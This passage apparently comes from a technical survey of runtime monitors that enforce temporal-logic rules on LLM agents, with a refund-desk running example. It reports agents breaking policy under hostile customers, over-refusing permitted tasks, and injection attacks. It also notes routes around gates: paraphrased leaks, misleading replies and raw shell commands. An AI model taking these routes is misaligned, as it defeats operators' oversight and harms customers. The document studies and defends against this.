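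Clarkson and Schneider (2008), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name. An ordinary property is a set of traces, and each run is either in the set or not. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it classifies the whole collection of runs that a system can produce. LTL formulas refer to one run at a time. Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014) and their co-authors therefore introduced HyperLTL, which can refer to several. In this notation, the secrecy rule is roughly:

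for all runs π and π′: G(π and π′ have the same non-secret inputs) → G(π and π′ have the same replies)

According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), requirements about knowledge and robustness also need comparisons between runs. For example, a robustness requirement might be that rewording a refund request does not change the decision.

A tester can look for violations by replaying a conversation with a different secret. One pair of runs with different replies refutes the formula, but matching pairs cannot prove it, because there are always more secrets and conversations to try. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two replies can differ even when the secret had no influence. To account for this, the tester has to fix the random choices or compare many replies for each secret.

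An operator who can monitor only one run could use a simpler rule, such as "no reply contains another customer's address". This rule catches a copied address, but not the delivery estimate.

### Rewriting the rule as the run proceeds

Alamdari and colleagues built TRAC, a monitor that has access only to a language model's inputs and outputs. At each step, a labelling program, which may be a language model, determines which propositions are true. TRAC then uses a technique called progression to rewrite the formula into one that the rest of the run must satisfy.

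The confirmation rule G(refund → F notify) stays the same for the first three steps of the refund run. At step 4, it becomes:

F notify ∧ G(refund → F notify)

The new first part records that the customer must still be notified. The notification at step 5 satisfies this requirement, and the original formula returns. If a formula reduces to "false", TRAC reports a violation, and if it reduces to "true", it reports that the run satisfies the rule.

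Automata can also monitor a run, but people can read a rewritten formula, and an operator can add a rule during the run without building a new automaton. It is less clear that rewriting saves space, because rewritten formulas, like automata, can become enormous in the worst case. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of common specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

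Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, the same condition as in SpecGuard's theorem. TRAC can still miss a final verdict. For example, X p ∨ X ¬p is true whatever happens next, but a program that simplifies formulas by basic rules might not reduce it to true until the next step. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression finds every final verdict if the simplifier recognises all formulas that are always true or always false. Such a simplifier exists but is slow. Alamdari and colleagues accept that TRAC can miss verdicts, citing an earlier argument that these cases seldom occur in real specifications.

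### Can a language model judge the whole log instead?

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models acting as judges, which were given a log and the rules in plain language and listed the violations. The logs came from agents in a delivery-planning task, the cooking game and a simulated science laboratory. TRAC used language models only to label individual steps. It had the highest F1 scores in all three settings, and even with a small labelling model it beat the largest judges. Giving the judges the correct propositions for every step did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that their errors came more from tracking the order of events than from recognising them.

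The labels were good in two of the three environments. Accuracy was 98–99% in the laboratory, and in the cooking game it was 87% for the smallest model and 98–99% for the others. In the delivery task it was only 77–79%, with almost no difference between a 7-billion-parameter model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible reason is that the labelling prompt covers a single action, whereas some delivery rules depend on what is already in the truck.

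The comparison somewhat favours TRAC because the reference verdicts come from TRAC with correct labels, so TRAC can err only when its labels are wrong. This version of TRAC also restarts the rule after each violation to count further ones, and a judge that handles repeat violations differently can lose points.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Alamdari and colleagues generated random logs of animals, shapes, colours and numbers, and asked models whether a complete log satisfied a formula. A simple formula required event A and, at some later step, event B. Smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart and did little better than chance at longer gaps, while the strongest models stayed accurate. With a formula that had 16 alternative sequences of events, the strongest models also got worse as the gaps grew, up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy also fell when the researchers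 increased the number of rules from 1 to 20 or described more objects at each step.

The models named in the paper date from 2024 and 2025 and had no tools. Newer models may handle longer gaps, and a model that can run code could label the steps and leave the temporal reasoning to a program, as TRAC does.

### Predicting a violation by sampling

The verdict "inconclusive" is based on all possible continuations, including ones that the system would never produce. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor relative to a model of the system, and the monitor's verdict becomes final once the observer knows enough to decide. If the shop knew that the front-desk agent always confirms refunds, it would not have to wait for the message. Nobody has such a model of a language model's behaviour, but we can generate some continuations and see what happens in them.

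TRAC's predictive version uses the agent's model to generate several possible continuations, each three steps long in the experiments, and runs the monitor on each. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that contain a violation. If 6 out of 20 do, the estimate is 30%. Other methods calculate the risk from a learned Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next.

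Sampling often misses rare violations. If one continuation in 1,000 breaks a rule, 20 samples will include no violation about 98% of the time. TRAC also samples continuations in which no new input arrives during the predicted steps, so its samples can show what the agent might do on its own, but not what it would do if a customer sent a manipulative message at the next step.

When the estimated risk passes a threshold, TRAC can intervene in three ways. It can generate five outputs and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations. It can add a plain-language version of the rewritten formula to the prompt and tell the agent to comply. Or it can take the next output from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but no task to complete.

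Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per environment. The agents received the rules at every step but still broke some of them. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three methods reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. This doesn't show that any one method works everywhere, and with three methods tried per combination, some of the improvements could be luck. The researchers chose models weak enough to break the rules fairly often, so the results provide little evidence about agents that rarely do. All three methods let the resulting output through even if it breaks a rule, so none of them makes a violation impossible, whereas blocking the action could.

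## Can a monitor stop an agent from ever breaking a rule?

A gate in front of an agent's tools can guarantee some rules by refusing calls, but not others. Which rules it can guarantee depends on what else it can do.

### What halting can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it just before it would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor observes only one run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor cannot predict later steps, and the run might stop at any moment, so it cannot let a run pass through a forbidden stage even if later steps would repair it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any policy meeting these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can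 only halt a run can enforce only safety properties.

The rule "no refund unless the approval still stands" meets all the conditions. The rule that a reply must not depend on another customer's secret fails the first condition, because checking it requires comparing runs. "Every refund is eventually confirmed" fails the second condition, because the run breaks the rule from the refund until its confirmation. A monitor that halted the run at the refund would block every refund, including those the shop was about to confirm.

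A monitor can't enforce every safety property, either. "Every customer gets an answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the front-desk agent after 59 seconds doesn't produce an answer.

A monitor that cannot enforce a rule can sometimes enforce a stricter one. In Schneider's main example, a program may not send messages after reading a file. This keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. A monitor that blocks everything prevents every forbidden action, so a claim of perfect enforcement means little without a measure of how much useful work the agent can still do.

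### Delaying and adding actions

Programs that guard AI agents usually refuse a bad call, return an error message and let the agent continue, instead of halting the whole run. Schneider writes that replacing a bad step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from halting, and the same rules can be enforced either way.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it may hold actions back or add its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires that a monitor's output always obey the rule (soundness) and that the monitor preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it (transparency). The paper proves that monitors with these extra powers can enforce a class of rules called infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it. The class includes every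 safety property, some liveness properties, and some that are neither.

"Every refund is eventually confirmed" belongs to this class if one confirmation can cover all pending refunds. The monitor keeps a proposed refund in a buffer until the front-desk agent tries to send the confirmation, then releases both. If the agent never tries to send it, the refund is never issued, so the rule still holds.

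This works in theory because nothing depends on the result of a buffered action. At the refund desk, the front-desk agent may be waiting for the payment service to report success before it writes to the customer. The refund and the message would then each wait for the other. Alternatively, the monitor could issue the refund and send a standard confirmation itself, but only if the email service is working.

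*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. Its agents end a session by calling a tool named "done", and the monitor blocks this call while a duty remains open. The monitor also shows the agent which call would make progress. But after a preset number of calls, it lets the agent stop anyway, so the rule can still go unfulfilled.

The advice matters because agents that only receive refusals often repeat the blocked call. On one set of retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini completed 21% correctly in all five attempts without the monitor and 40% with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 23% and 26%. Even with the advice, both models failed most tasks at least once.

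### Agent-C: a solver in front of the tools

Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025), checks rules written in a small language with five main predicates:

- Before: if one call happens, a matching call must have happened earlier.
- After: if one call happens, a matching call must follow.
- Seq: two matching calls must occur in a given order.
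- Forall: every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

A Before rule can compare the arguments of two calls and can also use the output of the earlier call, such as the user ID that a login returned. Rules can look up facts in the shop's database, such as who owns an order, through read-only functions that the tools' developers provide.

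Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or about some step. Suppose that approvals are tool calls too, and the rule is that a refund needs an earlier approval for the same order. The translation is:

for every step t: if the call at t is refund(o), there is a step t′ < t at which the call is approve(o)

Now suppose the policy-checking agent has approved order 17, and the payments agent proposes a refund for order 18. Agent-C proceeds as follows:

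1. It fetches any database facts that the rules mention.
2. It writes the run so far, plus the proposed call, as equations: step 1 is approve(17) and step 2 is refund(18).
3. It gives the equations and all the rules to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Later steps are still open, so Z3 can fill them in as it likes.
4. Z3 finds no solution, because step 1 is fixed and approves the wrong order. Agent-C discards the call before it reaches the payment tool.
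5. The language model tries again. If it proposes a refund for order 17, Z3 finds a solution and the tool runs.

When Agent-C retries with an open-weight model, it can rewind the text to the name of the tool and continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a new answer from the start. If the model uses up its retries, Agent-C makes a harmless call that records an error message, and the agent continues with that message in its prompt.

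The same check gives a weaker guarantee for an After rule, because the solver doesn't remove Schneider's limit. If every refund requires a later notification, Z3 can always satisfy the rule by placing the notification at a future step, so the refund goes through. When the agent wants to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker that rules out further calls. If the notification is still missing, the session ends with an error status, but the refund has already been paid.

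### What the theorem promises

The main theorem is that if a run complies with the rules so far, it still complies after any tool call Agent-C returns. A run "complies" if at least one continuation of it satisfies all the rules. A second theorem is that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules. It doesn't cover sessions that end with the error status.

The proofs are short because Agent-C returns a call only after Z3 finds a solution. If the solver runs out of time, the call does not go through.

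The theorem needs no assumptions about the language model, but it depends on the rules and the database facts. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* assumes that no other process changes the tools' data and that everyone sees the same version of it. At the refund desk, the policy-checking agent breaks the first assumption because it can revoke approvals. If it revoked one just after Agent-C read "approved", the payment tool could still issue the refund. The theorem would be true of the recorded run even though the shop had paid out after a revocation. To prevent this, the payment service itself has to check the approval and pay in a single operation.

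One of the paper's rules shows how a check can be too loose. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore satisfy the formula, and it would go through unless another rule or the tool itself checks who owns the card.

### Why Agent-C scores 100%

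The tests used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, and 34 adversarial tasks written for the paper. Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between ordinary and hostile customers. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones (24%). In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. The model tried to process the refund, although its instructions prohibited this.

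The 100% compliance score is expected because Agent-C never runs a call that makes compliance impossible. A lower score would have meant a bug, a rule still pending at the end, or a mismatch between the rules and the grading. The paper also reports that harm fell to 0%, but this follows from the first result, since a task counts as harmful only if the agent also broke a rule. The experiment shows that the system runs as designed and how often unguarded models break the rules, but it cannot test whether the rules are good.

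The figures for useful work are more informative because the theorem doesn't determine them. With the gate, utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule, rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports these figures in its conference version, and they match its results for the separate domains. The preprint's summary has higher figures, 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In both versions, the gate didn't reduce either model's overall utility. But the increase doesn't show that the gate makes agents more skilful, since an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule.

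The checks and retries take time. When the agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

### ContrAgent: separate checks for the agent and its environment

ContrAgent (September 2026) does not use the solver for its live checks. Its propositions are simple tests on tool calls, such as "the agent calls the refund tool", "the amount is at most 42 dollars" or "the agent has made fewer than three transfers". Each contract has one automaton for the assumption about the environment and another for the agent's guarantee. On the AgentDojo benchmark, checking a call typically took 0.16 milliseconds.

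The separation lets an operator see whether the policy service or the agent is to blame for a bad refund. But in contract theory, an agent has no duties once its environment has broken the assumption, so an attacker might be able to free the agent by breaking the assumption. ContrAgent therefore also blocks any event that permanently violates an assumption. If the event is a tool's reply, the gate can keep it from the agent but cannot undo what the tool has already done.

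When ContrAgent refuses a call, it can block the call, redirect it to a safer action or pass it to a human. The agent receives a message that names the contract and, where possible, the missing step.

Checking contracts one at a time can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose one contract requires a message to the customer after every refund, and another forbids messages to the customer after a fraud warning. If the payments agent proposes a refund after a warning, ContrAgent allows it because the refund itself violates neither contract. The agent then cannot send the required message without breaking the second contract. Agent-C would refuse the refund, because it gives all the rules to the solver together and no continuation satisfies both. ContrAgent checks for conflicts between contracts in advance, but these two pass because both hold in any run without a refund.

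### Following procedures

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks it does not carry out.

| Condition | Success | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
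| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Agent with the procedure in its prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% is measured against an agent that had never seen the procedure. An agent with the procedure in its prompt was already safe in 94% of forbidden tasks, so ContrAgent's larger gain over prompting is in completing permitted tasks. The prompted agent refused many of these, especially under long procedures. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of them, whereas the agent behind ContrAgent completed all of them.

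ContrAgent's safety advantage was much greater with a weaker model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Task success with ContrAgent dropped to 68%, because a gate cannot do the task for the agent.

The contracts did worse in a second test on the same benchmark. Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs of 23 models and caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute almost all of the misses to situations that no contract covered. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught only 55% of the unsafe recorded runs. These were not the same runs as in the live test, but the difference suggests that 98% is an optimistic estimate of what the contracts catch.

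Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the code began as a version of the company's open-source runtime, so the evaluation is partly the company testing its own technology. An independent replication would be valuable.

### Stopping injected instructions

AgentDojo tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent marks a value as untrusted if it came from a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. It then blocks calls that would send something to an untrusted target that isn't on the task's list of legitimate targets. Across recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%.

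The test favors ContrAgent in two ways. The list of legitimate targets comes partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator wouldn't have in practice. And because the runs are recordings, an attack counts as stopped after the first block, even though a live agent might have tried another route. A version with contracts learned from the attacks did better, at 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues scored it on the same attacks and treat the result only as a diagnostic.

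Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others achieved their aim through the text of its answer. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values. Better automata would not have caught any of these.

### Right result, wrong procedure

Grading recorded runs with the same contracts revealed rule violations that ordinary benchmark scores miss. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, gives an agent credit if the database is in the right state at the end. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 runs against 37 rules from the benchmark's own policy documents. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts at 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks. When all four attempts also had to follow the rules, its score was 0% in all three domains.

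Most of this gap comes from one minor rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of its successful runs. Without this rule, its scores rise to 59%, 26% and 19%, so the gap almost disappears in retail.

Some of the other violations are more worrying. In telecom, o4-mini reached the right final state in all four attempts on 26% of tasks, but on only 12% did it do so without breaking a rule. It often acted before looking up how much data the customer had used. Such an agent may be right by luck, and a benchmark that inspects only the final database would score it the same as an agent that checked first.

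### LEANGUARD: a proof about the code that runs

The theorems for Agent-C and ContrAgent are about algorithms and definitions, so a programming mistake could still let a forbidden call through. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address this in *LEANGUARD* by writing both the rules and the program that evaluates them in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs.

The rules use past-time operators such as "once" and "since", and can limit them to events about the same order or customer. A call can proceed only if at least one rule permits it, no rule forbids it, and it satisfies every requirement that applies.

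LEANGUARD treats missing data as an error and refuses the call. This matters for rules with a "not" in them. Suppose a refund requires that the customer is not under investigation for fraud, and the fraud service returns no answer. A poorly written program might treat "under investigation" as false, which would satisfy the requirement and allow the refund.

The central proof shows that, for every possible history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula under a separate definition of what temporal formulas mean. In the proof, the history runs from the newest event to the oldest, so "once" in the past becomes "eventually" in the reversed sequence. Further proofs extend the result to the whole decision to allow or refuse a call, including how errors are handled. Lean checks all the proofs when someone builds the policy, so none has to be checked during a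 conversation.

This closes the gap between the theorem and the decision code, apart from any bugs in Lean itself. To conclude that agents cannot cause a forbidden change, Sankar and colleagues still need the program to receive accurate information about the environment and every consequential call to go through it. The proof also doesn't cover the translation of company policy into Lean, or the step that decides whether a customer's words amount to consent. In the experiments, another language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen, and some of its confirmations were wrong.

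LEANGUARD also records calls still in progress. If a single-use refund call times out, the payments agent cannot issue it again while the outcome of the first call is unknown. Agent-C's theorem does not cover this case.

### The price of enforcement

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 of 1,390 sessions. With LEANGUARD they executed none, a result the researchers say holds "by construction". Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent received only a notice that its call had not run. When the notice also identified the rule that had failed and included a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference from unguarded agents could be due to chance.

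A language model acting as a judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of the guarded sessions with feedback, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. An audit traced some of these to the judge's mistakes. Others involved the faulty consent records or requirements that the Lean rules left out.

Refusals could become more helpful if the system also looked for an acceptable version of the call. In a separate test on recorded sessions, Lean searched for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, and proved that the rules allowed the changed call. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The live system doesn't use this search yet, and a repaired call would still have to pass the ordinary check.

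The rules interfered with legitimate tasks much more on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents in areas such as travel and finance. The success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the rules let agents read data but not change it, which prevented actions such as booking flights. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the user's own message contains the malicious request, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and legitimate success stayed at 75%. The overall reduction in attacks is therefore weak evidence that a policy allowing bookings and payments would be as effective.

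### What gets past the gate

In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD, but it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The agent made no permitted call in 158 cases and only read data in the other 131. These attacks did their damage through what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis, or a request for card details under a false pretext. Among customer-service and travel attacks judged only on the agent's reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%, a much smaller reduction than for attacks that need a tool.

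The shop could also put a gate in front of replies, as SpecGuard does. But "the agent is not misleading the customer" is harder to check than "the amount is at most 42 dollars" in a tool call, because of the same grounding problem.

A gate also has no access to the purpose of a call. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived. The policy-checking agent accepts the claim and approves a refund to the original card, and the payments agent issues it. The calls come in the right order with the right values, so every rule for the refund desk holds, and the gate enforces the policy-checking agent's wrong decision. The shop could require proof of non-delivery, but then some honest customers would not get their money back.

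Rewording can also defeat checks on where information came from. ContrAgent detects an untrusted value if it reappears intact, even inside a longer string, but it doesn't track information that the language model has rewritten. An agent that reads a confidential report and sends a summary in its own words might not repeat any value that the monitor can match.

Finally, some actions may never reach the gate in a form it can check. With a general command-line tool, for example, a single text command can delete files, contact a website or start another program. LEANGUARD refuses calls whose effects it cannot determine, and almost half of the 5,792 calls it refused for this reason on DTap were general shell commands. If an operator allows such commands because agents need them for their work, the payments agent might be able to contact the payment service directly and move money without the refund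 tool. The operator can guard against this by storing the payment service's password only in the gate, so that a direct request from the agent fails.

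## Does the formula say what its authors meant?

If a gate's formula differs from the shop's policy, the gate reliably enforces the wrong policy, even though every theorem about the gate is still true.

### Plausible formulas that fail

Suppose the shop wants a manager to hear about any refund that goes out on a revoked approval. With *alert* for the message to the manager, someone writes:

G((revoke ∧ refund) → F alert)

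The formula requires both propositions in the "if" part to be true at the same step, but each step at the refund desk contains only one event. The "if" part is never true, so every run satisfies the formula, including the one in which the shop paid after a revocation and no manager heard about it. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. The trigger has to look back:

G((refund ∧ (¬approve S revoke)) → F alert)

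The new part is true if someone has revoked an approval and nobody has approved anything since. It is true when the refund goes out, so the run now violates the rule. A correct formula can also become vacuous later. If a programmer renames the refund tool and nobody updates the definition of *refund*, that proposition is never true again, and every rule triggered by a refund passes without being tested.

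Rule 2 from the refund desk has no order numbers. An approval for order 17 therefore permits a refund for order 18, and a revocation for order 17 can block a refund that the policy-checking agent properly approved for order 18. The corrected rule is:

for every order o: G(refund(o) → (¬revoke(o) S approve(o)))

Even this formula can be wrong if its propositions are carelessly defined. MENTOR, the monitor that Anand and colleagues built to advise agents as well as block them, defines a proposition by a tool and a condition on the call. If the condition is missing, it counts as true. Without a condition that compares order numbers, approving any order would make *approve(o)* true for every order, and the original fault would return.

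The formula (¬refund) U approve confuses "until" with "eventually", because it demands an approval even when the shop rightly refuses the refund. Given this formula, MENTOR would treat the approval as an open duty and push the agent to obtain it. The right operator is W, "weak until", which also accepts runs in which the second event never happens:

(¬refund) W approve

Here p W q is short for (p U q) ∨ G p. The corrected formula means the same as "no refund without an earlier approval", so it still allows a refund after an approval has been revoked. It also doesn't require anyone to do anything, so a duty to answer the customer needs its own "eventually" rule. Anand and colleagues split their travel-booking rules this way because an agent could otherwise check the distance, book nothing and still comply.

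### How people misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied such mistakes after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, they surveyed 158 students from three runs of a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and in later rounds they also judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

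People made errors in all three tasks, most often when translating English into LTL, which is what writing a safety rule requires. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate slips from misunderstandings of the logic.

One question was to translate a sentence of the form "if this is ever true, that must always be true". An example at the refund desk is "if there is ever a fraud warning, the account must always be frozen". The word-for-word translation, F warning → G frozen, requires the account to be frozen from the first step, before anyone knew of a problem. The shop probably means G(warning → G frozen), which freezes the account from the warning onwards.

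Greenman and colleagues reused the most interesting first-round questions in later rounds, so the study is better evidence of which mistakes people make than of how often they make them in ordinary work.

Specialists' published rules can also differ from the policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* calls its refund rule "a faithful formal translation", but the rule would let money go to a stranger's gift card. Another rule in the paper is too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the printed formula accepts only the email lookup. The formula may be a shortened example, but if an operator used it as printed, customers who gave their name and zip code could not get their order details.

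### Where the "24.8% to 34.2%" comes from

A language model could write formulas for people who find them hard to write. In their survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues call specification "the bottleneck" and cite as evidence that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from natural language were semantically correct. They say that this figure is for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, but a reader could easily mistake it for the success rate for safety rules.

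Both numbers come from *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). A typical task describes blocks stacked in towers and asks for each tower to be turned upside down. The model has to write the starting arrangement and the goal in PDDL. A program then checks whether the result describes the same problem as a reference answer, even if the two are worded differently. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, after training on examples of the task.

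The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is a useful warning, since a tool can accept a formal description and solve it without a hitch even though it describes the wrong problem. But there are good reasons not to apply the 24.8% to temporal rules:

- The tasks contain no "always", "until" or "since". They describe one situation at the start and one at the end.
- The descriptions are long. About 80% of the problems in the dataset have more than 40 propositions, whereas a refund rule has two or three. A model that got each of 40 facts right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole description right only about 30% of the time.
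- Many errors had little to do with the meaning of the text. The models often declared types for objects in domains that don't use types, probably because they had seen other versions of the same puzzles in training. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

Cohen and Peled's *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (2024) reports a more relevant test, in which models translated 30 English sentences into past-time LTL. Given an explanation of the operators and three examples, GPT-4 got 28 right (93%), compared with 47% for Google's Gemini and 43% for GPT-3.5. Without the examples, GPT-3.5 got only 10%, so accuracy depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

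In one error, GPT-3.5 translated a "whenever" clause without the operator for "always in the past", so the rule applied to one event instead of all of them. This mistake would be easy to overlook in a policy. At the refund desk, refund → O approve without the G in front would similarly check only the first step of the run.

GPT-4's 93% comes from only 30 sentences, so a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 98% is plausible. The sentences were also easier than a company policy, because they already contained placeholders such as q1 and q2 for the propositions. Even if each rule has a 93% chance of being right, independently of the others, a library of 37 rules has only about a 7% chance of being entirely right.

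### Rules written by newer models

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* includes a small test of generated rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the retail policy to write rules for Agent-C, the system that checks each tool call with a solver. With these rules, an agent running on Qwen3-8B followed the policy in 100% of the ordinary retail tasks and completed 42.11% correctly, the same scores as with the handwritten rules.

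This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two sets of rules mean the same thing. According to the paper, the generated rules tend to include extra checks. The test also used only ordinary customers, who seldom try anything a missing rule would have stopped. The 17 adversarial retail tasks from the same paper would have been a harder test.

Anand and colleagues compared several newer models as rule writers for MENTOR, measuring how often an agent completed a task correctly in all three attempts. On company tasks such as installing software, an agent running on Qwen3 completed 68% with rules from GPT-5.5 and 64% with rules from Claude Opus 5, but only 34% with rules from either Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. On retail tasks, it completed 46% with rules from Claude Sonnet and 39% with rules from Claude Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. These figures measure the agent and the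 rules together, not the accuracy of the translation alone. They show that the choice of rule writer can matter a great deal, and that a good result in one domain may not carry over to another.

### Checks on a written formula

A model or a person can translate the formula back into English for someone who knows the policy to check. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) builds this step into AutoSafeLTL, a system that translates English into LTL, back into English, and then into LTL again. Translating back can reveal a missing condition or a reversed order. But a model can render (¬refund) U approve as "no refund until approval", which sounds right and hides the mistake. A better translation states the consequence, "every request must eventually get an approval", which a manager would recognize as wrong without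 knowing any logic.

**Satisfiability and vacuity.** A satisfiability test checks whether any run satisfies the formula, which catches rules that contradict themselves. A vacuity test checks whether the rule's trigger can ever occur. For the faulty manager rule, a solver would search for a run in which *revoke* and *refund* are true at the same step. It would find one unless its input specified that each step contains only one event, so the test needs some facts about the system as well as the formula. A simpler check is to count how often the trigger occurs in old logs. If the shop paid 900 refunds last month and *refund* was never true, the definition of *refund* is wrong.

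**Conflict detection.** Some rules clash only in certain situations, such as a rule requiring a message after every refund and one banning messages after a fraud warning. To find that clash, a solver has to look for a run that satisfies both rules and F(warning ∧ F refund). No such run exists, so the shop, not the solver, has to decide whether to rule out refunds after a warning or change one of the rules.

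**Comparison with trusted restrictions.** AutoSafeLTL checks whether every run that a new formula allows is also allowed by a set of trusted rules. If not, it produces a run that the formula allows and the rules forbid, and a language model revises the formula. If the formula is "no refund without an earlier approval" and a trusted rule requires the approval to still be in force, the check would produce a run much like the one that cost the shop money, with an approval, then a revocation, then a refund. A self-contradictory formula passes this check because it allows no runs, so the satisfiability test should come first.

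The trusted rules can also be wrong. AutoSafeLTL's printed example is a driving rule of the form G(p → q) → G r, where p means the car goes straight for 500 metres or turns right, and r means it goes straight for a kilometre and arrives at its destination. The middle part, q, joins three moves with arrows, apparently to describe a route: turn right, go straight, then turn left. But in logic the arrows relate facts at a single step. If a car never turns right and goes straight in the same step, the first half of the formula is true. The second half then requires the car to be arriving at its destination at every step, including the first. AutoSafeLTL reports a 0% violation rate against its trusted rules, but complying with a rule like this one is not evidence of safe driving.

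**Test traces.** People who can't read LTL can still say whether a particular run should be allowed. The table compares their answers with the results of three versions of the approval rule, the last of which is the corrected version with order numbers.

| Run | Should it be allowed? | G(refund → O approve) | (¬refund) U approve | Corrected rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| request 17, approve 17, refund 17 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
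| request 17, refusal, notify | yes | yes | no | yes |
| approve 17, refund 18 | no | yes | yes | no |
| approve 17, revoke 17, refund 17 | no | yes | yes | no |

The first two formulas differ only on the refused request, so a tester who tries only bad refunds would miss the "until" mistake. A good set of tests needs runs the rule should allow as well as runs it should forbid.

MENTOR automates this check. One language model writes the formulas, while another writes test traces from the company manual and labels them as compliant or not. An ordinary program lists where the formulas and labels disagree. The first model then revises its formulas or challenges the label, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. Anand and colleagues say that final agreement is some evidence that the rules match the manual, but not proof. If the models all misread a sentence the same way, they will agree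 on the wrong rule.

The test traces can be wrong as well. When Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 for traces, 12 of the 90 that should have satisfied a rule didn't, and 5 of the 90 that should have violated one didn't. They also used such traces to test 15 finished monitors. The test gave the right result for 11 and rejected the other four, which were correct. No faulty monitor passed, but nearly all of the 15 were correct.

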